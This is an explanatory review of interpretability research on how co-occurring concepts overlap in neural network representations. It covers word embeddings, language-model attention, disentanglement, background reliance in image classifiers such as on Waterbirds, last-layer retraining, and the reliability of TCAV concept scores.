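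A network can place a concept near the concepts it often appears with before it can tell them apart, so a sensible arrangement is weak evidence that the network represents each concept well. Prieto and colleagues selected the words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variation explained, and found that these words also formed meaningful clusters. With 200 dimensions, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had their own regions within a larger science cluster, although the autoencoder could only partly reconstruct many of them.

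The clusters and circles reappeared with a different body of web text, and in a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) that had to list the words it had seen so far. But in all these tasks the network only has to record which words occur together. The experiments show that co-occurrence is enough to produce such shapes, but not whether it produces them in a full language model.

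Co-occurrence is not the only thing that shapes a network's representation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities co-occurred more than others, yet the network's activations contained a map. A linear probe could place cities it hadn't trained on, explaining 98% of the variation in their coordinates. Keeping only the activation directions that encoded the coordinates left accuracy on the task at 93%, while removing them reduced it from 98% to 22%. The network had built the map because the calculation requires coordinates. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that, in image classifiers, the classes that clustered together were those the network tended to confuse, and that correlations between classes in the input did not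 explain the arrangement. "Wolf" and "husky" could therefore overlap because the animals look alike, even if no photograph contains both.

### Predicting the shape from word counts

For word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, there is a theory that goes from counts to geometry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result about how methods such as word2vec learn these vectors. If the vectors have enough dimensions, then to a good approximation

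overlap of words i and j = log [ P(i and j near each other) / (P(i)·P(j)) ]

The overlap here is the dot product of the two vectors. It is positive for words that appear together more often than chance, negative for words that appear together less often than chance, and zero for unrelated words. Overlap in these models is thus almost defined by co-occurrence in the training text.

Karkada and colleagues add an assumption about symmetry, namely that how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the number of months between them. January and March are then related in the same way as June and August. The table of overlaps for the twelve months has the same pattern in each row, shifted by one place, and the main components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The position of month t along the nth pair of components is

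a_n·cos(2πnt/12) and a_n·sin(2πnt/12)

If co-occurrence fades exponentially with the distance between months, the amplitudes a_n shrink as n grows. The pair of components with the largest amplitude completes one cycle a year, which puts the months on a circle, and the smaller pairs add ripples to the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. For places, it predicts that the main components vary slowly across the map.

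Embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia matched these predictions closely. Some of the mismatches show that the geometry reflects how people write about time, including accidents of vocabulary and of what Wikipedia covers. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they relate to neighbouring years differently than other years do. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

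The researchers then looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by recording its activations at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Months formed a circle and years an open curve. For American states, the main components varied slowly across the map, as they did in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into vectors. This is good evidence that the theory describes something real in larger models, but it is mostly a comparison of shapes. Nobody retrained a language model on altered text to see whether its circle would change. The activations also contained patterns unrelated to geography or history. The largest component for the states separated names that the model splits into two pieces, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and years with the same final digits had similar activations because the model processes digits one at a time. Context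 also mattered. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, its activation moved back towards the circle over successive layers.

### Deleting the co-occurrences

Even if co-occurrence causes overlap, deleting the examples in which two concepts appear together may not prevent it. Karkada and colleagues tried the equivalent on their word counts. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their overlaps closely matched the associations that the researchers had deleted.

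The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the words that appear near a month indicate its place in the year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. According to the theory, the effect is so robust because the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the deletion affects only the 144 entries that link months with months.

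This result depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. With fewer dimensions, training keeps the table's broad patterns but loses isolated exceptions, such as the zeros for the months.

By the same reasoning, removing every photograph of a leashed dog might not separate "dog" from "leash" inside a network, because both would still appear with parks, pavements and people out walking. A slightly different experiment on images is consistent with this. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) estimated which training images contributed most to an image classifier's representation of snakes, deleted the top 10,000 and retrained the classifier. A probe detected snakes as accurately as before, but they measured only the probe's accuracy, so the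 direction for "snake" may have shifted.

### Co-occurrence in a working language model

A word embedding is fixed, but a language model changes its representation of each word from layer to layer, partly through attention, which copies information from earlier words in the text into the current one. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a reason why simple word counts should matter here. They measured the average attention from each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens (words or parts of words) to each of the others, and these averages correlate strongly with co-occurrence. A word can only draw information from words that are present, so its average representation over many texts comes to include information from the words it usually appears with.

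Adler and colleagues tested how much the averages explain by replacing attention with them and predicting each token's average activation at every layer. They repeated the test with plain co-occurrence counts from within five words on either side, and with a baseline in which each token passes through the network alone. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and true activations, after subtracting the overall mean.

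| Prediction from | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Each token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2. That is a generous reading of their table, since co-occurrence counts close only about a third of the gap between the baseline and measured attention in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-2. However, the baseline starts from the model's trained embeddings, which may already reflect co-occurrence, so these fractions could understate its effect. The low score for Qwen-3 is hard to interpret because its calculation was numerically unstable.

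The influence of co-occurrence is clearest early in training. Adler and colleagues took saved versions of three Pythia language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and replaced the attention of frequent tokens with an average that ignores word order. For roughly the first 100 training steps, this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, which were already improving fast, so what the models had learned by then depended on which words were present rather than on their order. Soon afterwards, the models began to use the specific context, and the replacement harmed their predictions more and more. Representations in a finished model therefore have one component that reflects which words usually appear together and another that depends on the specific text, and Adler and colleagues argue that co-occurrence alone can't account for the geometry.

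### Earlier attempts to force concepts apart

Before sparse autoencoders, many researchers hoped to train networks that would separate concepts from the start. In the representations they wanted, which they called disentangled, each coordinate would change with only one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour. Most of them used variational autoencoders, which learn to generate images from a few coordinates that vary independently.

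Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the underlying factors is impossible from unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions about the model and the data. For example, if two independent quantities follow the same bell curve, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are also independent and follow the same bell curve, but each is a mixture of the original two. A network that uses the mixed coordinates can generate the same images, so the images alone can't show which coordinates are the original ones. In experiments, the methods enforced the intended mathematical properties, but without labels the researchers couldn't tell which trained models had separated the factors well. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled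 Representations* (2020), added that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

That proof concerns factors that vary independently, as they did in most of the test data at the time. Correlated factors make the problem worse, because training then disfavors the separated solution instead of merely failing to favor it. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of foot length and body height. A model with one independent coordinate for each would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as tall people with large feet. Real photographs contain few tall people with tiny feet, so this model would fit the data worse than one with a coordinate for overall size. Träuble and colleagues proved that if the factors are correlated and the model's coordinates are independent, a perfect fit to the data requires entangled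 coordinates.

They then trained 4,260 models on artificial images in which pairs of factors were correlated to varying degrees. In one set of images, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on that set, even the one that best separated the factors had two coordinates that each mixed size and angle. One coordinate tracked the main trend, in which size and angle change together, and the other tracked deviations from it.

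Such mixing is milder than the merger in the one-dimensional dog example, because two mixed coordinates can still contain all the information about two factors. Träuble and colleagues found that the models could handle combinations absent from their training data, and that a few labels after training were enough to realign the coordinates. Training on pairs of images that differ in only some factors also helped, much as matched pairs help a probe. Research on disentanglement has since relied more on such partial supervision. Sparse autoencoders are again trained without labels, with the added assumption of sparsity, and correlated features cause problems for them too.

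### A record of the world or an obstacle

These results support two views of overlapping directions. One is that overlap accurately reflects which things go together. December does belong with Christmas, and a network that lets one support the other uses its limited space better. The other view is that overlap makes concepts harder to isolate. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) stresses that changing one overlapping feature inevitably disturbs the others. Overlap also creates spurious connections between features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider a central problem for explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on a single example.

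Overlap between the representations of different words can help a network on familiar data. "Beatles", for example, is easier to reconstruct when other words interfere than when none do. But the overlap reflects correlations in the training data, which may not match those in the world. The kinks at the world wars in a representation of years come from what Wikipedia's contributors chose to write about. Similarly, a network trained only on leashed dogs cannot learn from that data that dogs also appear without leashes. Prieto and colleagues note that interference stops aligning with the signal when new data has different correlations, and Träuble and colleagues similarly argue for separating factors that are correlated in training. A model that merges foot length with height may fail on people of another age or sex, and it cannot be used to predict what would happen if one changed without the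 other.

So the same overlap helps on typical inputs and misleads on exceptions, which the researcher needs to test her direction. She would be wrong to call the overlap an error of the network, but it would be a worse mistake to assume that a useful arrangement must keep the concepts separate.

A researcher who looks for one direction per concept may find it, but that direction may overlap with those of other concepts. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, every word has a single direction, including the months on their circle, but other words also affect many of these directions. The researcher then faces the earlier choice between a pattern and a filter. The pattern for dogs includes the part they share with leashes, so steering along it will probably also add some leash. The filter doesn't respond to leashes, but it can use only the part of the dog direction that leashes don't share.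 That part is 87% of the full length when the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, 44% at 0.9 and 14% at 0.99.

A linear probe may not be enough to find concepts, even when the network has kept them distinct. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear step such as the ReLU. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variation in the months, although no month was perpendicular to all the others. But in an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words passed the linear test, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. A linear probe could therefore miss a rare concept that is present. And since the linear test used ordinary text, in which words appear alongside the words they usually occur with, passing it doesn't guarantee that the decoder responds to the word alone.

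Looking for groups of related features may be more realistic than looking for individual ones. *Spectral Superposition* describes a model in which features for a hand game overlap with each other, as do features for a coin toss, but the two groups are perpendicular. In a network like that, a researcher could cleanly separate the features for walking a dog from those for making tea, even if she could not fully separate the dog feature from the leash feature.

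## Objects and backgrounds in image classifiers: what is encoded and what is used

Researchers can directly measure how much two concepts overlap in a small autoencoder. With classifiers of real photographs, they mostly started by testing behaviour. They moved an object out of its usual setting and checked whether the network still recognised it. Classifiers often fail this test, but failure is weak evidence about whether the network encodes the object.

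### From cows on beaches to Waterbirds

In the best-known example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

The study used those pictures only as an illustration and took its measurements from camera traps, which photograph whatever animal passes a fixed spot. A classifier trained at ten locations misidentified 19% of the animals in new images from the same places and 41% at nine places it had never seen. Cropping the images to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and camera type also change from place to place, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect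 of scenery.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much ordinary networks depend on backgrounds, the researchers compared two sets of composites. In one, each object's background came from another image of its own class, and in the other it came from a random class. Because both sets were cut and pasted, the comparison largely controls for traces of editing. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds.

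Waterbirds has become a standard test, and it lets the experimenter control the correlation between bird and background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes, with 95% of each type of bird on the matching background. The 4,795 training images divide as follows.

| | Land background | Water background |
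|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Bird and background correlate at 0.87 in the bird images, compared with 0.67 for the dogs and leashes in the researcher's photographs. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the bird images correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst-performing combination. Worst-group accuracy, the second figure, is the usual measure of how much a network depends on a spurious correlation. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had probably memorised those exceptions without learning anything that helped it classify new waterbirds on land.

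### Current models

Larger and newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps to make plausible empty scenes, and built a separate library of cut-out objects.

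When an object appeared on a plain or noisy background instead of in its original photograph, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points. When the object was removed and only the scene remained, six representative models still picked the correct class out of ImageNet's 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time. Across all 35 models, the correct class was among the top five guesses for up to about 40% of these scenes. About a quarter of the wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one.

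The researchers then pasted in objects that fitted the scene less and less well. They measured fit by comparing ten classifiers' final-layer weights for the original object's class with those for the new object's class. Accuracy fell in every model, by 9 to 19 points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting objects. Measuring distance with features that other networks had learned independently gave the same decline, but distances based on word meanings or a dictionary's hierarchy gave curves of a different shape. The decline therefore follows visual similarity as classifiers represent it, rather than relatedness in general. Natural landscapes accounted for most of the interference, while for some backgrounds, more often those with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the fit got worse.

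The background can help a network identify an object. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, gives the example of a blurred shape on a desk, which is much easier to identify as a keyboard when there is a monitor behind it. A network that ignored such evidence would do worse on ordinary photographs. But the monitor is a confound for someone trying to locate "keyboard" inside the network, even when it helps the network identify the object.

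Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and InternVL, could infer a scene from a single object. They showed the models 2,392 objects, each with the rest of the image painted grey. LLaVA chose the correct scene from eight options 59% of the time and InternVL 53%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Both did better on objects that appear almost exclusively in one kind of scene, as expected if they had learned from co-occurrence.

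The scene information does not depend entirely on recognising the object, since the models still chose the right scene in 42% and 31% of the cases where they misidentified the object. On the same images, removing the background raised LLaVA's object recognition accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

Vilas and colleagues also compared activations at the patches the object fully covers, with and without the background. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL. The pixels in those patches were identical, so the difference came from the rest of the picture. A probe restricted to the patches that show the dog would therefore still get information about the leash or the park.

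### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird might not encode the bird properly, or it might encode both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found strong evidence for the second explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary composites and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

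| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it did worse than chance on images of them. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on data where bird and background were uncorrelated. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The bird therefore contributed to the decision even when a contradictory background outweighed it.

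If the weighting is the problem, changing the weights should fix it. The method, called deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

- Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the correlated images.
- Discard its last layer, which is a linear classifier, and freeze everything before it.
- Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which the four combinations are equally common.

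On Waterbirds, this correction raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a method that uses group labels throughout training. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, where few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gain was smaller on a text task, testing whether two sentences contradict each other, where it rose from 65.9% to 74.7%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on test images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, because the background is a useful clue in that mix.

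The new last layer is a linear probe fitted to balanced data, except that its output becomes the network's output. Its success means that the final activations already contained a direction that separates the birds well on either background. Similarly, if a network trained on leashed dogs misclassifies dogs without a leash, it hasn't necessarily merged "dog" with "leash", because a probe fitted to balanced photographs may still find "dog". Successful retraining also doesn't show that birds and backgrounds lie along perpendicular directions, since a filter can separate concepts whose directions overlap.

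*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to find out what special training methods change. One such method, group DRO, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. Its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds was 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After both networks received a new last layer, their accuracies were 90% and 91.1% respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no special method kept an advantage of more than one or two points. These methods had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and hardly affected how well the network encoded the object.

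### Where the encoded object came from

Waterbirds results are weaker evidence than they seem about what a network learns from correlated data, because the networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took one of these pretrained networks and, without training it on the correlated images, fitted only a new last layer to balanced images. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network had also trained on the correlated images. For a larger network, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Most of the information the last layer needed was present before any training on the correlated images, so the experiment mainly shows that this training didn't destroy it.

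Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top half showed an easy feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, which was harder to classify but always determined the correct label. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy on mismatched images. A linear classifier fitted to balanced data could still use their final activations to distinguish 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy.

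Cars and trucks were the exception. When the correlation was perfect, the network did not encode them well enough for a new last layer to recover them. But when the correlation was 99%, the classifier identified all three kinds of picture almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. Evidently, the few mismatched images led the network to learn the hard feature.

Other results also show limits to retraining only the last layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. On images where the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Some of the shift toward shape therefore depends on changes to earlier layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly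 Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical images, last-layer retraining can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Bersch and colleagues found both kinds of failure in vision transformers, newer networks that divide an image into patches and then combine the information from them. The researchers applied the network's output weights to each patch's activation to see which class it favoured. In some errors, called "found but lost", many patches favoured the right object but the final answer was wrong. In one model, the right class was in the top five for 98.7% of these errors. A rule that sometimes replaced the first choice with the second corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong, although the researchers had tuned it on the same images.

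But these cases grew only modestly as backgrounds became less fitting. Most of the decline came from images in which few patches showed any sign of the object. The network may have failed to encode the object in those images, or it may have encoded it in a form that the output weights don't use. A probe fitted to balanced composites might distinguish these possibilities.

### Which of two predictive features wins

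In the domino images, the network favoured the digit because it was easier. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) studied this preference for easier features systematically, using drawings that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two kinds of image classifier, then fitted linear probes to see which of these properties the activations encoded.

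Even before training, when its weights are random, a network encodes a good deal. Probes read colour best, then shape, then texture. In the next experiment, two properties matched perfectly, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either property was enough to predict the label. The trained networks encoded colour better than shape and shape better than texture, the same order as before training. The property they encoded less well was sometimes harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

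Suppose all the dogs in a training set stood on grass. If the order that Hermann and Lampinen found carries over to photographs, the network might encode green better than the shape of a dog. Even a carefully balanced probe for "dog" would then be weak.

A network can also rely on an easy feature when a harder one is more reliable. In another experiment, each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The researchers varied how often an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, matched the label. A hard feature, which requires combining inputs nonlinearly, matched it 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. Linear probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

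This seems to conflict with the domino experiment, where networks learned a hard feature that they barely used. The difference is probably that the bottom half of a domino always matched the label, so learning it reduced the network's errors on dominoes whose top half was misleading. In the strings, the hard feature was wrong 10% of the time, and the network had only 256 examples to learn from. The object in a photograph usually predicts the label reliably, so the domino result is the closer analogy as long as the training data contains a few exceptions to the usual pairing of object and background. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) follows up this work with similar drawings and, as its title indicates, adds learning order and position as influences.

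A network won't necessarily encode a property well just because it correlates with a useful one. When shape determined the label and colour was only correlated with it, training generally left colour as easy to read from the network as before, or made it harder. Colour became slightly easier to read only when the two matched 90% of the time. A moderate correlation between dogs and leashes might therefore have little effect on how well a network encodes leashes.

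### Planted signals and the tools for finding them

In all these experiments the researchers knew which correlation to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether common interpretability tools would reveal a signal to someone who didn't already suspect it.

They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating age from X-rays of hands, grading X-rays of knees and recognising dog breeds. To confirm that a network had learned the planted signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class trained with the signal, they counted the network as relying on it. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every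 signal and class.

The tools were heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an output, TCAV scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The study used three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the explanation for an image containing the signal with an ideal one that points only to the signal. The network relies on the signal, so a close match is good.
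- Cause for concern compares the explanations that a relying network and a normal network receive for images without the signal. If they are alike, nothing will alert the auditor.
- False alarm compares the same two networks on images that contain the signal. If the explanations are alike, the tool may implicate a signal that the normal network ignores.

The researchers scored how similar heatmaps were on a scale from close to 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, heatmaps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against the ideal heatmap, so they did find a known, visible signal. But heatmaps from normal networks also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network uses it.

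On X-rays without the tag, heatmaps from networks that rely on the tag and from normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal. On their scale, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ for three of the methods. An auditor would still struggle to use this difference, because she has no normal network for comparison and the difference doesn't identify the tag.

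TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished networks that relied on these features from normal ones. Testing for blur did not distinguish them. When the researchers tested only the medically relevant concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the two networks' scores. The scores may still have differed, but reliance on the tag left no clear trace in the other concepts. An auditor who tests only "fur", "tail" and "snout" probably won't discover that a dog classifier uses leashes, though testing "leash" might reveal it.

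Influence rankings had a similar limitation. If the auditor chose an image with the signal, more training images with the signal appeared near the top, but she had to know which image to choose. In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the signal, and argues that some may be effective after all.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw no explanation gave classifiers that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 4, whether or not they had received the warning. Each type of explanation lowered the median to 3 among participants who had received no warning.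 Only participants who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected these classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

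## Concept activation vectors tested on synthetic images

TCAV scores distinguished networks that relied on a planted hospital tag from normal ones. But each score depends on the examples used to fit its concept activation vector (CAV), and those examples can also contain properties that happen to occur together. Synthetic images make this problem easier to study because whoever generates them decides which properties occur together and can change one without changing the others.

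### From examples to a score

Kim and colleagues defined the procedure for one concept, one class and one layer of the network:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Record the network's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.
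3. For each image of the class, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class's output rises as the activation moves along the CAV.
4. Find the share of these images for which the output rises. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure with other random images and test whether the scores differ from those of meaningless directions.

The quantity in the third step is the directional derivative, or sensitivity:

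S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · CAV

Here a(x) is the activation for image x, and h is the part of the network that turns this activation into the class's output. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output rises as each entry of the activation increases. The score is then

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept almost always raises the output, and a score near 0 means it almost always lowers it. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues typically fitted 500 CAVs and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

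The TCAV score depends on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so a slightly contaminated CAV can get the same score as a pure one. Suppose the output for "dog" depends only on the dog direction u, while the researcher's CAV for "leash" is the leash direction v plus 0.1u, because her leash photographs contained a few more dogs than her random ones. A step along this CAV slightly raises the output for every photograph, so "leash" gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as "dog".

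The significance test won't catch this error, because it is designed to reject CAVs whose scores vary with the choice of random images, and the leash CAV includes a dog component every time. Using more random images would make the CAV more stable but wouldn't remove that component. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. TCAV scores may remain unstable even with many random images, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of the sensitivity for images where it is close to zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) address this instability in *α-TCAV* by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function.

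Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. However, the examples for the caption concept were captions with all the other pixels shuffled, so they contained no recognisable cab or cucumber. The test supports TCAV when the examples isolate the concept, which is hard to do with natural photographs.

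### Three sets of coloured shapes

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements to study what happens when concepts are associated. Each image contains four objects, which vary in size, brightness and position. The simpler version of the dataset uses three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). Its 69 classes are all the combinations of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted blue squares", and one image can belong to several classes.

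The classes are meant to provide a ground truth that photographs lack. A network that identifies all 69 correctly has to distinguish the colours, shapes and textures, so the researchers know that it encodes them. A striped triangle belongs to "striped triangles" whatever its colour, so they infer that an accurate network does not need colour for this class.

They trained small convolutional networks on three versions of the data that differed only in how red and triangles were associated:

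- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be blue or green.
- In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

For each concept, the researchers fitted 30 CAVs with the same positive examples but different random images. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the CAVs of each pair of concepts. They also compared CAVs for the same concept with one another to see how high the similarity could realistically go.

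"Red" and "triangle" had no positive association with the first dataset and a small one with the second. With the third, the cosine similarity between the two was close to the similarity of each concept with itself.

The association also affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also had a high score, although colour does not define the class. The small cosine between "red" and "triangle" therefore did not guarantee a low score for "red".

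### Whether the network uses red

Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. They conclude that the network is unlikely to use red for this class, and attribute the score to the association between the two CAVs.

Perfect accuracy on this dataset doesn't show that the network ignores colour. Every red object in the second version is a triangle, so a network could treat any red striped object as a striped triangle and never be wrong. It would need shape only to identify the blue and green striped triangles. Such a network would use red, yet it would classify the 2,374 images as well as one that ignores colour. Perfect accuracy does rule out a network that requires red, because that network would miss the blue and green striped triangles.

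A network that recognised every triangle by its shape could still use red as extra evidence. The high score might be correct, because TCAV measures changes in the output for a class, and red could raise that output without changing any decision.

To find out, the researchers could have recoloured the striped triangles or shown the network a striped red circle. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, had already run such a test on a simpler problem. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. They then flipped the colour of each test bar, leaving its position and width unchanged, and measured the average change in the output, which they call the causal concept effect. The effect was zero, and the network made the same prediction for both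 versions of a bar, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. When they trained a network on bars with balanced colours, TCAV correctly scored colour as unimportant.

This is much better evidence that TCAV can give a high score to a concept the network ignores. It doesn't settle whether the Elements network ignores colour too. One bar in ten had the unusual colour, so a network that relied on colour would have made errors on the bars, but in the second Elements dataset a network can treat red objects as triangles without making any errors.

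Such edits are harder to make in photographs. Goyal and colleagues propose using a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept, but they warn that the model can learn the same correlations and add cars when used to add bicycles.

### How triangles got into "red"

The images used to define "red" could explain the high score even if the network wasn't mixing concepts. Each positive example contained four red objects with random shapes and textures, limited to combinations that occurred in the dataset. In the second dataset, all four were therefore triangles. The negative examples were random images containing all the shapes, so a classifier can separate the two sets by shape as well as colour.

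If the resulting CAV contains even a small triangle component, and the network uses triangles but ignores colour, "red" can still get a high TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues may be right that the score is misleading, but their probe images could be the cause. They could check this by fitting the CAV for "red" in the same network with images from the first dataset, where red objects come in every shape.

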